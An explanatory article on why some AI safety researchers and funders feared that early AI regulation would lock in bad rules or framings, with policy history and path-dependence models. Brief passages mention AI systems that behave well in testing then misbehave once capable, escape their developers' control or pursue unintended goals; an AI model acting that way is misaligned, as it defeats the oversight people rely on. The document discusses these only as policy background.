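# Fears that premature AI regulation would lock in misguided rules and framings

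## What the fear of premature AI regulation says

"AI regulation" covers laws that differ in the technology they apply to, whom they bind and the harm they address. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from screening applicants with software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias, measured by comparing selection rates between groups. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish how they guard against single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

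From about 2015, some of the people most worried about AI causing mass casualties argued that it was too early to press governments for binding rules. They feared premature regulation, meaning binding rules that a government adopts before anyone understands the risk, or how to reduce it, well enough to write them well. They thought a bad early rule would waste effort and also make a good rule harder to pass once the danger was clear, because the bad rule would stay in force or settle how lawmakers thought about AI.

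### The people and the harms

Safety researchers are people who work mainly on preventing catastrophic risk from advanced AI, in technical research or in policy. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, through misuse or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. A California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines the risk more exactly and lists three routes to damage on that scale. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

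Present harms, which deployed AI systems already cause, include discrimination in hiring, privacy loss and deception. They are much easier to measure than catastrophes that haven't happened. Under the New York law, an auditor can use data on past applicants to compare how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). There is no equivalent data on AI catastrophes, so regulators trying to prevent them have to rely on forecasts, laboratory tests and theory. Much of the worry about regulating too early comes from this difference in evidence.

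A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that meet this description change as the technology advances, which makes the definition awkward to use in a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it. California therefore classifies a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning.

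### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the fear is a causal argument with four links:

1. Safety advocates draw attention to the dangers of AI.
2. Officials act before anyone understands the danger, or the remedies, well.
3. The resulting rule is wrong, or rests on a wrong framing of the problem.
4. The rule or the framing resists correction after people know better.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky described the start of this chain: publicity contributes to inaccurate media portrayals, which make premature regulation more likely. The practical conclusion is that people who care about catastrophic risk should be sparing with publicity and should not yet lobby for rules. This conclusion follows only if all four links in the chain hold.

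If officials would regulate AI whatever safety advocates did, keeping quiet would not prevent regulation and would leave the drafting to people who have thought less about catastrophe. Karnofsky partly conceded this at the time, calling premature regulation "already a live risk" and considering grants to institutions that would analyse when, if ever, governments should step in. New York's hiring bill, which AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) dates to February 2020, is some evidence that officials would act anyway, because nothing in its subject matter suggests that warnings of catastrophe prompted it.

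The step from attention to ill-informed action also assumes that waiting brings understanding. Waiting may not be enough, because AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and a government may have no way of getting it without a rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can make the evidence harder to gather. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. If officials come to understand the risk through rules like this, it makes little sense to postpone the rules until they understand it.

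An early rule might also turn out to be sound. Thin evidence makes mistakes more likely, but some measures would help under almost any account of the danger. *GPT2 five years on* quotes a passage in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recommends sticking to such measures. The argument also works only if a wrong rule is worse than having no rule in the meantime. A clumsy law that lowers the risk somewhat, and that lawmakers later improve, has not done the damage the argument predicts.

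Finally, the mistake has to last. If lawmakers can fix a bad rule within a year or two, the harm is limited to some misdirected compliance work, and they may learn something from the mistake. Clark thinks such reversals are rare ("Policy is a ratchet") because governments seldom give up powers. Colorado does not fit that view well. In May 2026 the state replaced its broad 2024 AI law. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

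The argument needs all four links to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each link an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 60 per cent each, the total is 13 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and a low total doesn't make the fear unfounded, since even a 13 per cent chance of spoiling the law that would have prevented a catastrophe is serious. But the calculation should also include the chance that no adequate law arrives in time.

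### Four ways the rule could be wrong

People who fear premature AI regulation often have different mistakes in mind. There are four main ones, and a single law can contain several of them.

A rule can rely on a poor proxy for an uncertain risk. Officials cannot directly measure how dangerous a model is, so they regulate something they can measure, such as the computation used to train it, and hope that it tracks the danger. When the technology changes, that measure can stop matching the danger, so the law misses dangerous models trained with little computation and burdens harmless ones trained with a lot. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht complains that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act kept writing rules for the current technical paradigm, only for the field to move on. He makes the same point about the compute thresholds in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

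Another worry is that lawmakers will address only present harms. Colorado's new law applies to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines this as a decision that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law would not cover a chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen, because that help would not influence any such decision. A consumer protection law need not cover that risk, so safety researchers have grounds for complaint only if such a law uses up time, attention or political will needed for a law on catastrophic risk, and whether it does is an empirical question.

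Some provisions favour established companies. An audit or a legal review costs roughly the same for a firm of twenty people as for one of twenty thousand, so a duty that is a minor expense for a large company can keep a small one out of the market. Large companies can also afford to send people to every consultation and suggest the definitions used in the rules. The result is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Not every AI law favours large companies. California puts its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and its legislature stated in the act that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

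Lastly, officials might take the catastrophic risk seriously but misunderstand it. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control of advanced AI, told the White House it was concerned that a system would very effectively pursue a goal that was not quite what its programmers meant. It said researchers' concerns had little to do with films in which machines become conscious and rebel. An official who expected something like those films would look for signs of malice or awareness and overlook a system that followed its instructions but had a badly chosen goal.

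People who share this fear disagree, though, about what counts as a misreading. The policy analyst Dean Ball, according to Wiblin's summary of his views in the introduction to their interview, worries that early laws will focus on rogue AI when the real problem is the concentration of power. A law aimed at systems that escape human control would come close to addressing the problem MIRI sees, but it could be the mistake Ball fears.

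### Rules and framings

Policy is the broadest term in this debate and covers whatever a government decides to do about AI, including paying for research, buying systems for its own use, holding an inquiry or leaving things alone. Regulation is the part of policy made up of binding rules, with penalties for breaking them. The distinction matters because many of those who feared regulation wanted other kinds of policy. In its letter to the White House, MIRI advised against "broad regulatory interventions" and, in the same passage, recommended incentives for AI developers to cooperate instead of racing each other.

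A framing is a rule's starting definition of the problem, including what the law regulates and against which harm. For example, *AI Act*, the European Commission's introduction to the law, explains the need for rules by pointing out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so cannot tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. That concern leads easily to classifying AI systems by their use, with CV-sorting software in the high-risk class. Someone who began from the danger of an engineered pandemic would more naturally have classified them by their capabilities.

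Both rules and framings can be locked in. Rule lock-in means that a legal provision stays in force, or keeps shaping conduct, after most informed people would have written it differently. For example, a statute might keep a compute threshold long after it had stopped picking out the most capable models. Framing lock-in means that the first definition of the problem keeps shaping later laws even when the first rules change. The essay *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* raises this worry from the safety side, arguing that advocates who win regulation without explaining the risk of extinction may find it harder to amend the law later to cover that risk.

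Rules can change while the framing behind them lasts, as the revisions of 2026 show. Colorado repealed its 2024 provisions and enacted new ones, but both laws are organised around consequential decisions. The EU postponed some of the AI Act's main duties while "maintaining the law's main provisions and risk-based approach", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote. Taken alone, the changes to the rules suggest that lock-in is weak. The survival of the framings is not enough to show that it is strong, because lawmakers may still think those framings are right. Showing lock-in would require evidence that lawmakers would choose differently if they were starting afresh.

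### How the fear differs from the business argument

A more familiar objection, made by businesses and many economists, is that early regulation slows innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually provide too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strong regulation worsens the shortfall and discourages experiment. In practice, the objection tends to be about money and deadlines. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote to Colorado's attorney general on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He asked that duties begin no sooner than twelve months after the final rules appear, and that the state publish an estimate of compliance costs.

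Businesses could still object to a rule that is expensive to follow, even if everyone agreed that it was well aimed and understood the danger it addressed. The safety researchers' fear would not apply to such a rule, because it is what they hoped to get by waiting. They were unsure whether a rule would help or do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from 2020, calls this doubt "sign uncertainty" and says the funder often could not tell whether achieving a given policy goal would be good or bad for society in the long run. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, says that in 2020 this doubt extended to whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

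The arguments overlap, often in the same person. One reason Karnofsky thought regulation would be counterproductive in 2016 was that it could slow the development of useful systems. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed AI governance work at Open Philanthropy, wrote in April 2023, as a personal opinion, that the United States over-regulates in general and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he did not object to regulation as such. In the same paragraph he called for "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" of AI, citing a survey in which half of the experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

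Safety researchers who fear premature regulation have used almost the same words as people who object to it on business grounds. An article in the National Law Review that urges caution about new AI laws warns that early rules may "lock in current technological paradigms", and a piece in Lawfare argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. But the safety researchers expect to want strong rules later, so unlike the business objectors they have to decide when to stop waiting. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that AI could go from a toy to something world-changing in that time. Someone who waits for certainty may therefore wait too long to get a law at all. Ball, who is no enthusiast for regulation, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after new "reasoning" models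 had impressed him.

### A short timeline

- **2016:** The White House science office asks the public for views on AI, including its safety and control. MIRI advises against broad regulation.
- **2021:** The European Commission publishes its draft AI Act in April. New York City enacts its hiring-software law in December.
- **2023:** Safety researchers and their funders turn to policy in earnest, and some now call for binding rules.
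- **2024:** The AI Act enters into force on 1 August, the date given in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Colorado enacts its first broad AI law.
- **2025:** California enacts SB 53 on 29 September. Wharton's *SB 53* describes it as the first US statute to focus squarely on AI safety.
- **2026:** Colorado's governor signs the replacement law on 14 May. An amendment to the AI Act takes effect on 27 July and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), moves most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

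## Why researchers and funders thought it was too early, 2015–2022

In 2016, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, though nobody had yet built the technology he was planning for. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years, and defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did significant good. If he was right, regulating them would slow useful work and protect people from very little. It might also drive research underground or abroad.

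Karnofsky had other worries because he was trying to build a new field. He wanted to fund people to study how a terrorist group or an authoritarian government might misuse advanced AI, but he feared that people working on such risks full time would have an incentive to attract as much attention to them as possible, which would make bad regulation more likely. He also thought that AI researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks if it seemed likely to lead to regulation.

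Such hostility would have hurt, because Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to play a major role in technical safety work. His team had requested conversations with 35 researchers and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were about AI risk in general, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would have reacted to a campaign for regulation, and the expectation of hostility was a reasonable guess.

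### The case for working on policy anyway

Karnofsky also saw this fear as a reason to fund some policy work. He thought premature regulation was already a risk, so he was willing to fund public analysis of AI regulation, even if the analysts did nothing for years but argue against government intervention.

The right conclusion depends on what would happen without the grant. If nobody in government is thinking about AI, a new institute that publishes on its dangers could start the chain of events that ends in a bad law. If officials are already thinking about AI, the institute adds little to their interest.

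Open Philanthropy's staff had reasoned similarly in a report on the same cause before Karnofsky's essay. They called it premature to advocate regulation because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well, but they guessed that funding the field would make premature regulation less likely. Governments might regulate AI whatever funders did, and more thought beforehand could improve the rules. Closer study would also make regulation more likely only where it proved necessary. And if computer scientists visibly paid attention to the risks, officials might see less need to step in. However, a field that only looked responsible would reduce the demand for rules just as well.

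Karnofsky did not explain how a policy institute would avoid the incentive he had described. People whose job is to work out when governments should regulate AI also benefit when the subject seems urgent. His remedy seems to have been careful selection. He wanted thoughtful, credible analysis, with technical experts closely involved in choosing what to fund.

### MIRI's advice to the White House

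Near the end of its submission to the White House science office, MIRI spent half a sentence recommending against broad regulation. It did so because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI, and because AI research could save lives and solve social problems in the near term.

The form of advanced AI was uncertain, as well as its timing. MIRI wrote that experts largely agreed that AI would one day surpass humans at general reasoning, but disagreed about what such a system would look like. It might be an autonomous agent, a decision-support system spread across many machines or a team of humans and AIs. A rule written for one of these could easily fail to cover the others.

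In most of the submission, MIRI asked for technical research on how to specify goals that capture what a system's operators intend, and how to make systems pursue those goals reliably and tolerate errors in their design. For error tolerance, researchers might look for a goal that lets people switch the system off but gives the system no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown. Nobody knew how to do this in 2016, so a regulator could not have required it. MIRI described the research as the best tool available for now and a way to learn what else would be needed.

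One argument in MIRI's submission could have led to regulation. MIRI expected the risks to grow if developers worked under time pressure, since people afraid of losing a race cut corners on safety. It held that policy should above all ensure that developers deploy transformative systems carefully and without haste. Binding rules are an obvious way to stop a race because they apply to everyone at once, but MIRI preferred incentives to cooperate. It did not discuss what to do about a developer who refused to cooperate.

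### Others who said it was too early

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, held a view close to MIRI's. In 2015 he told the BBC's Ahmed, in *Google’s Demis Hassabis*, that it was "much too early to think about regulation", because nobody yet knew the right things to regulate. He contrasted AI with embryology, where lawmakers can point to a physical procedure and ask whether they want it. He wanted the debate about risks to start immediately, decades before the technology became powerful. He also expected experiments over the next ten years to show what a regulatory framework might contain.

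Hassabis ran a company that regulation would have constrained, which is a reason to treat his testimony with caution. But he had said roughly when his argument would stop applying, and he seems to have kept to that. By June 2026, according to Stanford GSB (2026), he was calling for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with AI, and he worried that competition between laboratories would become a race to the bottom.

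AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) is the most detailed statement by people who did not expect a catastrophe. AI100 is a long-running Stanford project, and its first panel had 17 members from universities and industry. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and doubted that superhuman robots were possible. Like Karnofsky, it warned that missteps could drive AI underground. It expected public fear and suspicion to cause those missteps, which would hinder work on making AI safe.

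The panel was more interested than Karnofsky or MIRI in what kind of rule works. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* draws on a study of corporate privacy practice in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, vaguer goals combined with demands for transparency and real enforcement led companies to hire privacy professionals and adapt their practices as technology changed. This is an argument for broad, well-enforced rules, and it would apply just as well to a mature technology. The study compares five countries that differ in many other ways, and Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote it, sat on the committee that oversaw the panel.

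AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* called for more technical experts at every level of government, more money for research on AI's social effects, and the removal of legal obstacles to that research. For example, it was unclear whether American computer-crime and copyright laws let academics and journalists take apart a company's AI system to test it. The panel expected that existing regulation would need to change, sometimes fundamentally, in some of the areas AI would enter. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay by Amitai and Oren Etzioni in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the panel's consensus that attempts to write a single law for all of AI "would be misguided", since AI isn't any one thing and the risks differ from one use to another. The Etzionis, one of whom had served on the panel, thought the prospect of machines escaping control was too speculative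 to justify any limits, but they wanted countries to explore a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Two analysts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued for "permissionless innovation" in comments to the White House inquiry. Under this general rule, governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems when they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. In their comments, which the blog Technology Liberation Front reprinted, the analysts cited an estimate that AI would be worth between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion over ten years, and warned that regulators overrate their ability to predict.

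People worried about catastrophe could accept the warning about prediction but not the plan to fix problems later. Karnofsky had described how an AI system might appear safe in testing and start to misbehave only once it was capable enough and had access to the real world. If the first clear failure is a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct the problem afterward. Mercatus treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave AI alone, while Karnofsky and MIRI treated it as a reason to do research quickly, so that somebody would know what to ask for.

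None of these people emphasized the claim that a bad rule would be hard to remove, which later versions of the fear depend on. Karnofsky and MIRI did not make it in their 2016 texts. The harms Karnofsky described would occur while a law was in force, though some side effects might outlast it. A laboratory that had moved abroad might stay there, and researchers who had learned to distrust safety advocates might go on distrusting them. AI100 came closer, predicting that near-term policy decisions would probably have long-lasting effects on how AI developed. The panel wanted governments to take care over those decisions but did not suggest delaying them.

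### The reply that AI policy already existed

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thought the whole question of "too early" was confused. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, took as their targets Hassabis and Andrew McAfee, co-author of the bestseller *The Second Machine Age*. McAfee had tweeted in 2015 that it was "way too early" for explicit AI policy. (In the same tweet he recommended the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks.)

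Their first objection was that AI was already in use and governments were already shaping it. AI ran search engines, advertising and the routing of Uber drivers. Some of what Brundage and Bryson called de facto AI policy was direct. The US Department of Transportation had agreed that a self-driving system could count as a car's driver, and the military paid for much AI research. Patent law, liability law and research tax credits affected AI without mentioning it. Other policies, such as those on schooling, had little effect on AI's development but would need to take account of it.

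If that is right, a government that delays AI legislation still has an AI policy, made up of whatever older laws apply. Brundage and Bryson added that policy can speed up or redirect a technology as well as restrict it, and that it can matter most early in development. They gave little argument for this last point. If it is true, it also weakens the case for waiting, because early choices would shape the technology whether or not anyone had thought about them.

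The reply only partly answers Hassabis's remark about regulation, because he was talking about binding rules and Brundage and Bryson mostly proposed other measures. They wanted a federal commission to coordinate AI policy, more civilian research money (including for safety), a service to help charities and local governments use AI, and regular planning for different futures. They worried that government knew too little, and gave the example of the Transportation Department having to call in NASA to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. MIRI had asked for research funding, and Karnofsky for expert analysis, so the two sides were closer on what governments should do in 2016 than "too early" suggests. They disagreed more about whether the rest could safely be put off. Whether safety researchers lost anything by putting it off is a separate question.

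### Policies that might do harm

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had been making grants on AI policy for about five years, and its doubts had become more general. Writing for Open Philanthropy late that year, Muehlhauser suggested that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might raise catastrophic risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. This gave a reason for Karnofsky's worry about research moving abroad. Muehlhauser was just as unsure about the opposite policy. Speeding up AI might make politics less zero-sum by making economies grow faster, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

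This "sign uncertainty" matters a great deal to a funder. Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. The grant produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 per unit. If the 60 per cent is instead split evenly between doing nothing and doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), and each unit costs $100,000. The grant still does more good than harm on average, but a funder with better uses for the money will turn it down.

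Open Philanthropy could decline to campaign for regulation because it could do more good elsewhere, without believing that regulation was bad. A government can't use its authority over AI for some other cause. If a law has a positive expected effect, a foundation's better options are no reason for a government not to pass it. People who took the funder's caution as advice to lawmakers read more into it than the reasoning supports.

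Despite this caution, Open Philanthropy funded work in Washington at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises governments, and at the Wilson Center, which ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. It also paid for scholarships, academic work on AI governance, and research on how to gain high confidence that an AI system will behave as intended. This funding was close to what Karnofsky had proposed in 2016.

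In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed on whether faster or slower progress in AI was safer, and there might have been less agreement than a few years before. One reader, who had helped governments with long-term planning, replied that useful goals were fairly easy to find, such as equipping key officials to make good decisions about AI. Muehlhauser answered that people disagreed about that too, though they more often objected that it would achieve little than that it would do harm.

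He guessed that the decisive period for AI policy, if it came this century, would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He advised people who cared about catastrophic risk to spend the time before then building expertise and a reputation in government and industry, so that they could act once they knew what to recommend. The plan makes sense if the period begins in 2045, but if it began in 2025, even people who took the advice at once had only four years to prepare.

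### How many people agreed

These documents show what the field's leading funder and one of its best-known research institutes thought. Karnofsky described his views as fairly representative of the colleagues who worked on AI with him. The field was small enough for the views of two organisations to matter. MIRI's revenue in 2014 was about $1.2 million, and the budget of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was about the same. The documents don't show that most safety researchers shared the view, because they are largely official statements and essays by a foundation's staff, with little from individual technical researchers speaking for themselves.

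Some people disagreed from the start. Issues in Science and Technology quotes Elon Musk, who paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first programme of research grants, as inclined to think that AI needed some regulatory oversight, perhaps internationally. In 2015 the institute invited proposals for research centres that would compare AI policies, including mandatory regulation. According to Muehlhauser, there was no majority position by 2021. The record shows at most that doubt about regulation was widespread among the people who directed money and strategy, and that some of them therefore advised holding off.

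### The list of 2023

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published in April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his earlier doubts, said that much had changed, and listed twelve policies that he thought would probably reduce the risk. Nine would put duties or restrictions on AI developers, chip makers or data centres. For example, developers would need a licence to build a frontier model, and would have to protect it against theft, let an independent auditor help test it, and report certain incidents. The government would track advanced chips, and large computing centres would have an emergency off switch. The other three policies would fund safety research, fund information security research, and let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

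He was still unsure whether such policies would help. He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that there were many ways they could do more harm than good. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but now he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board, but wrote that the opinions were his own.

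Two things help explain why Muehlhauser was willing to recommend rules anyway. First, policymakers now had something definite to regulate. Hassabis had complained in 2015 that there was nothing like the physical procedures of embryology, but by 2023 the most capable models depended on large clusters of specialised chips, which a government can count and license. Second, Muehlhauser thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than to slow it down immediately, and he left out measures whose only benefit was delay, such as denying AI developers the "fair use" exception in copyright law. A government can build the ability to slow AI down before it knows exactly when to use it, which answers part of the case for waiting.

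MIRI, which had advised the White House against broad regulation, moved much further, and by 2024 it wanted governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Muehlhauser's list was more modest, but the economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), objected that requiring security features on chips looked like a plan to surveil all computing, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood it. He predicted that it would drive a lot of activity underground, as Karnofsky had feared of regulation in 2016.

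## How an early rule becomes hard to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

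Collingridge's dilemma concerns technologies, but a rule can become entrenched in much the same way. Legislators can change it most easily in its first months, when they have hardly seen how it works, and changing it gets harder once companies and officials have organised themselves around it. The dilemma therefore doesn't settle whether to regulate AI early. Waiting is the bigger risk if AI becomes entrenched faster than a bad law does, but people who fear premature regulation expect the law to become entrenched faster.

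Expert opinion can also become hard to change. Collingridge worried about research fields dominated by a few people, and Genus and Stirling give the example of lead. In the 1930s, the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, came to determine the threshold for safe exposure, which was wrong. Regulators who seek advice from a young field run this risk because it has few experts to advise them or dispute the advice they get.

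Collingridge preferred decisions that people could take in small steps, with low fixed costs, so that they would find mistakes quickly and pay little to fix them. He did not recommend doing nothing until the facts were known.

### Why switching gets more expensive

Path dependence means that early steps make it harder to change course later, so their order and timing affect the outcome. The economist Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typing textbooks taught that layout, and someone who learned it on one machine could use it on another, so each sale made the next buyer more likely to choose it, whatever the merits of other layouts. Critics deny that QWERTY beat a better layout. The economist Brian Arthur listed four conditions that produce path dependence: high set-up costs, skill that comes with use, benefits from doing what others do, and a wish to back the option that will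 win.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argued that these conditions are common in politics, and that the competition and learning that correct mistakes in markets are weaker there. The article is mostly theory, so it gives good reasons to expect that some laws will outlast their usefulness but little idea of how many do.

Compliance costs are the most obvious way an early AI law could become hard to change. Suppose a company spends $2 million on a record-keeping system that the law requires. A better law that required different records would mean paying again. Pierson avoids the term "sunk costs" for such spending because economists say to ignore sunk costs, whereas this spending keeps producing a benefit for as long as the rule stays. Even a company that opposed the original bill may therefore come to oppose the law's repeal. That opposition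 depends on companies having already built the system. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before the main duties applied, when companies had less of this investment to protect.

A rule also creates jobs. New York's hiring law requires independent audits, so the auditors who learn to do them have a reason to defend the requirement, and the officials who enforce it become better at that than at anything new. Pierson cites the economic historian Douglass North's observation that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Once established, organisations can last a long time. Pierson also cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled a large share of the population, usually more than 1 per cent. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. This evidence is about membership groups,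 and it doesn't show that auditors could keep a law in force after everyone else had turned against it.

Legislatures add veto points, stages at which someone can block a change. In most US states a bill needs the approval of both chambers and usually the governor, so people who like the existing law can keep it by blocking a change at any one of these stages. Some legislators make laws hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold power later. Other politicians see little reason to fix problems that their successors will face. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, he declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians would often have the same reason to leave a flawed AI law alone, since they would face the argument now and a successor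 would get the benefit.

But veto points also stop bad rules from passing. A country with many of them should pass fewer premature laws but have more trouble removing those it does pass. It is unclear whether this makes early lobbying more or less dangerous.

Courts can settle the meaning of a vague rule. A judge has to decide, for example, when software "materially influences" a hiring decision. Companies then rely on that reading, and later judges tend to follow it. If another legislature copies the phrase, its courts may look to the same cases. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) uses precedent as an example of a process in which early events affect the odds of a result without determining it, because courts sometimes overturn earlier decisions.

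Technical standards, like the QWERTY keyboard layout, can become hard to change once many people rely on them. A law might require "appropriate" testing and leave engineers to agree on what that means. Once software suppliers have built their products around one test, a customer who wants a different test has to pay extra for it. Suppliers may keep using the old test even after the law changes.

Finally, the rule may spread to other countries. The best-known version is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to make one product that meets EU rules than to make two, and foreign governments may use the EU text as a model for their own laws. Copying by governments makes the rule harder to undo, because the foreign laws stay in force even if the EU amends its own. Companies that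 follow the EU rule abroad only for convenience, by contrast, can stop everywhere once the EU relaxes it.

Pierson also offers a psychological mechanism for how framings get locked in. Politics is confusing and gives little clear feedback, so people rely on "mental maps", absorbing the information that fits them and filtering out much of the rest. An official who first met AI as a problem of unfair hiring might treat a report about dangerous biological capabilities as outside their area, and one who first met it as an extinction risk might do the same with a report about hiring.

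The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have objected that path dependence matters only if somebody could have avoided the mistake. They argue that it makes little sense to call a result inefficient if people did the best they could with what they knew. This objection doesn't refute the fear of premature regulation, because people who hold that fear think lawmakers could avoid the mistake by waiting. Liebowitz and Margolis also hold that avoidable mistakes are rare in markets, since investors can profit from backing the better option, but Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution.

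Pierson concedes that governments have one advantage over markets in that they can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system. He thinks that case was fairly easy because the main difficulty was getting people to change at the same time. Changing the format of an AI company's safety report would probably be easy for the same reason, but abolishing a licensing agency with several hundred staff would not be.

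### Two model laws in an urn

A mathematical model called a Pólya urn illustrates how much difference an early step can make. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Suppose red stands for a model law that regulates uses of AI, such as hiring, and blue for one that regulates the most capable AI models. Each draw then represents a state copying one of the existing laws at random.

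The first state is equally likely to copy red or blue. If it copies red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next state copies red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The expected final share of red has also risen to 2/3. The next draw has a 2/3 chance of being red, which would make red 3/4 of the urn, and a 1/3 chance of being blue, which would bring red back to 1/2. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Every later draw also leaves the share unchanged on average.

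That average covers a wide range of outcomes. After a red first draw, the chance that red's final share is below some fraction x is x². Setting x to 1/2 gives 1/4, so the first state's choice gives red an advantage, but blue still ends up with the majority a quarter of the time.

Later choices matter much less. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red raises red's share only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. Correction also gets harder. A campaigner who wants balance has to persuade one state to choose blue when there are two reds and one blue, but ten states when there are twenty reds and ten blues.

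The urn model leaves out much of how states make laws. States don't copy each other at random. They can see how a law worked elsewhere and choose the other one if it turned out badly. They can also pass both laws or write a third. California's choice matters more than Wyoming's because more companies have to comply with it. The model also never removes a ball, but legislatures repeal laws, and Congress could override all the states' laws at once.

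Page also points out that in a Pólya urn, the next draw depends only on how many balls of each colour there are, not on the order in which they arrived. Drawing three reds and then a blue has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. Drawing a blue and then three reds has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, and leaves the same balls in the urn. The urn therefore shows the value of a head start, but it can't represent a state whose definitions everyone borrows because it legislated first.

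Politics may also counteract an early lead. Page describes a "balancing" urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so in the long run the urn always approaches an even split. Something similar happens if one side's victory makes the other side organise. A state law on hiring software, for example, might annoy safety researchers enough that they write their own bill. Nobody can tell from the theory alone which urn AI legislation resembles.

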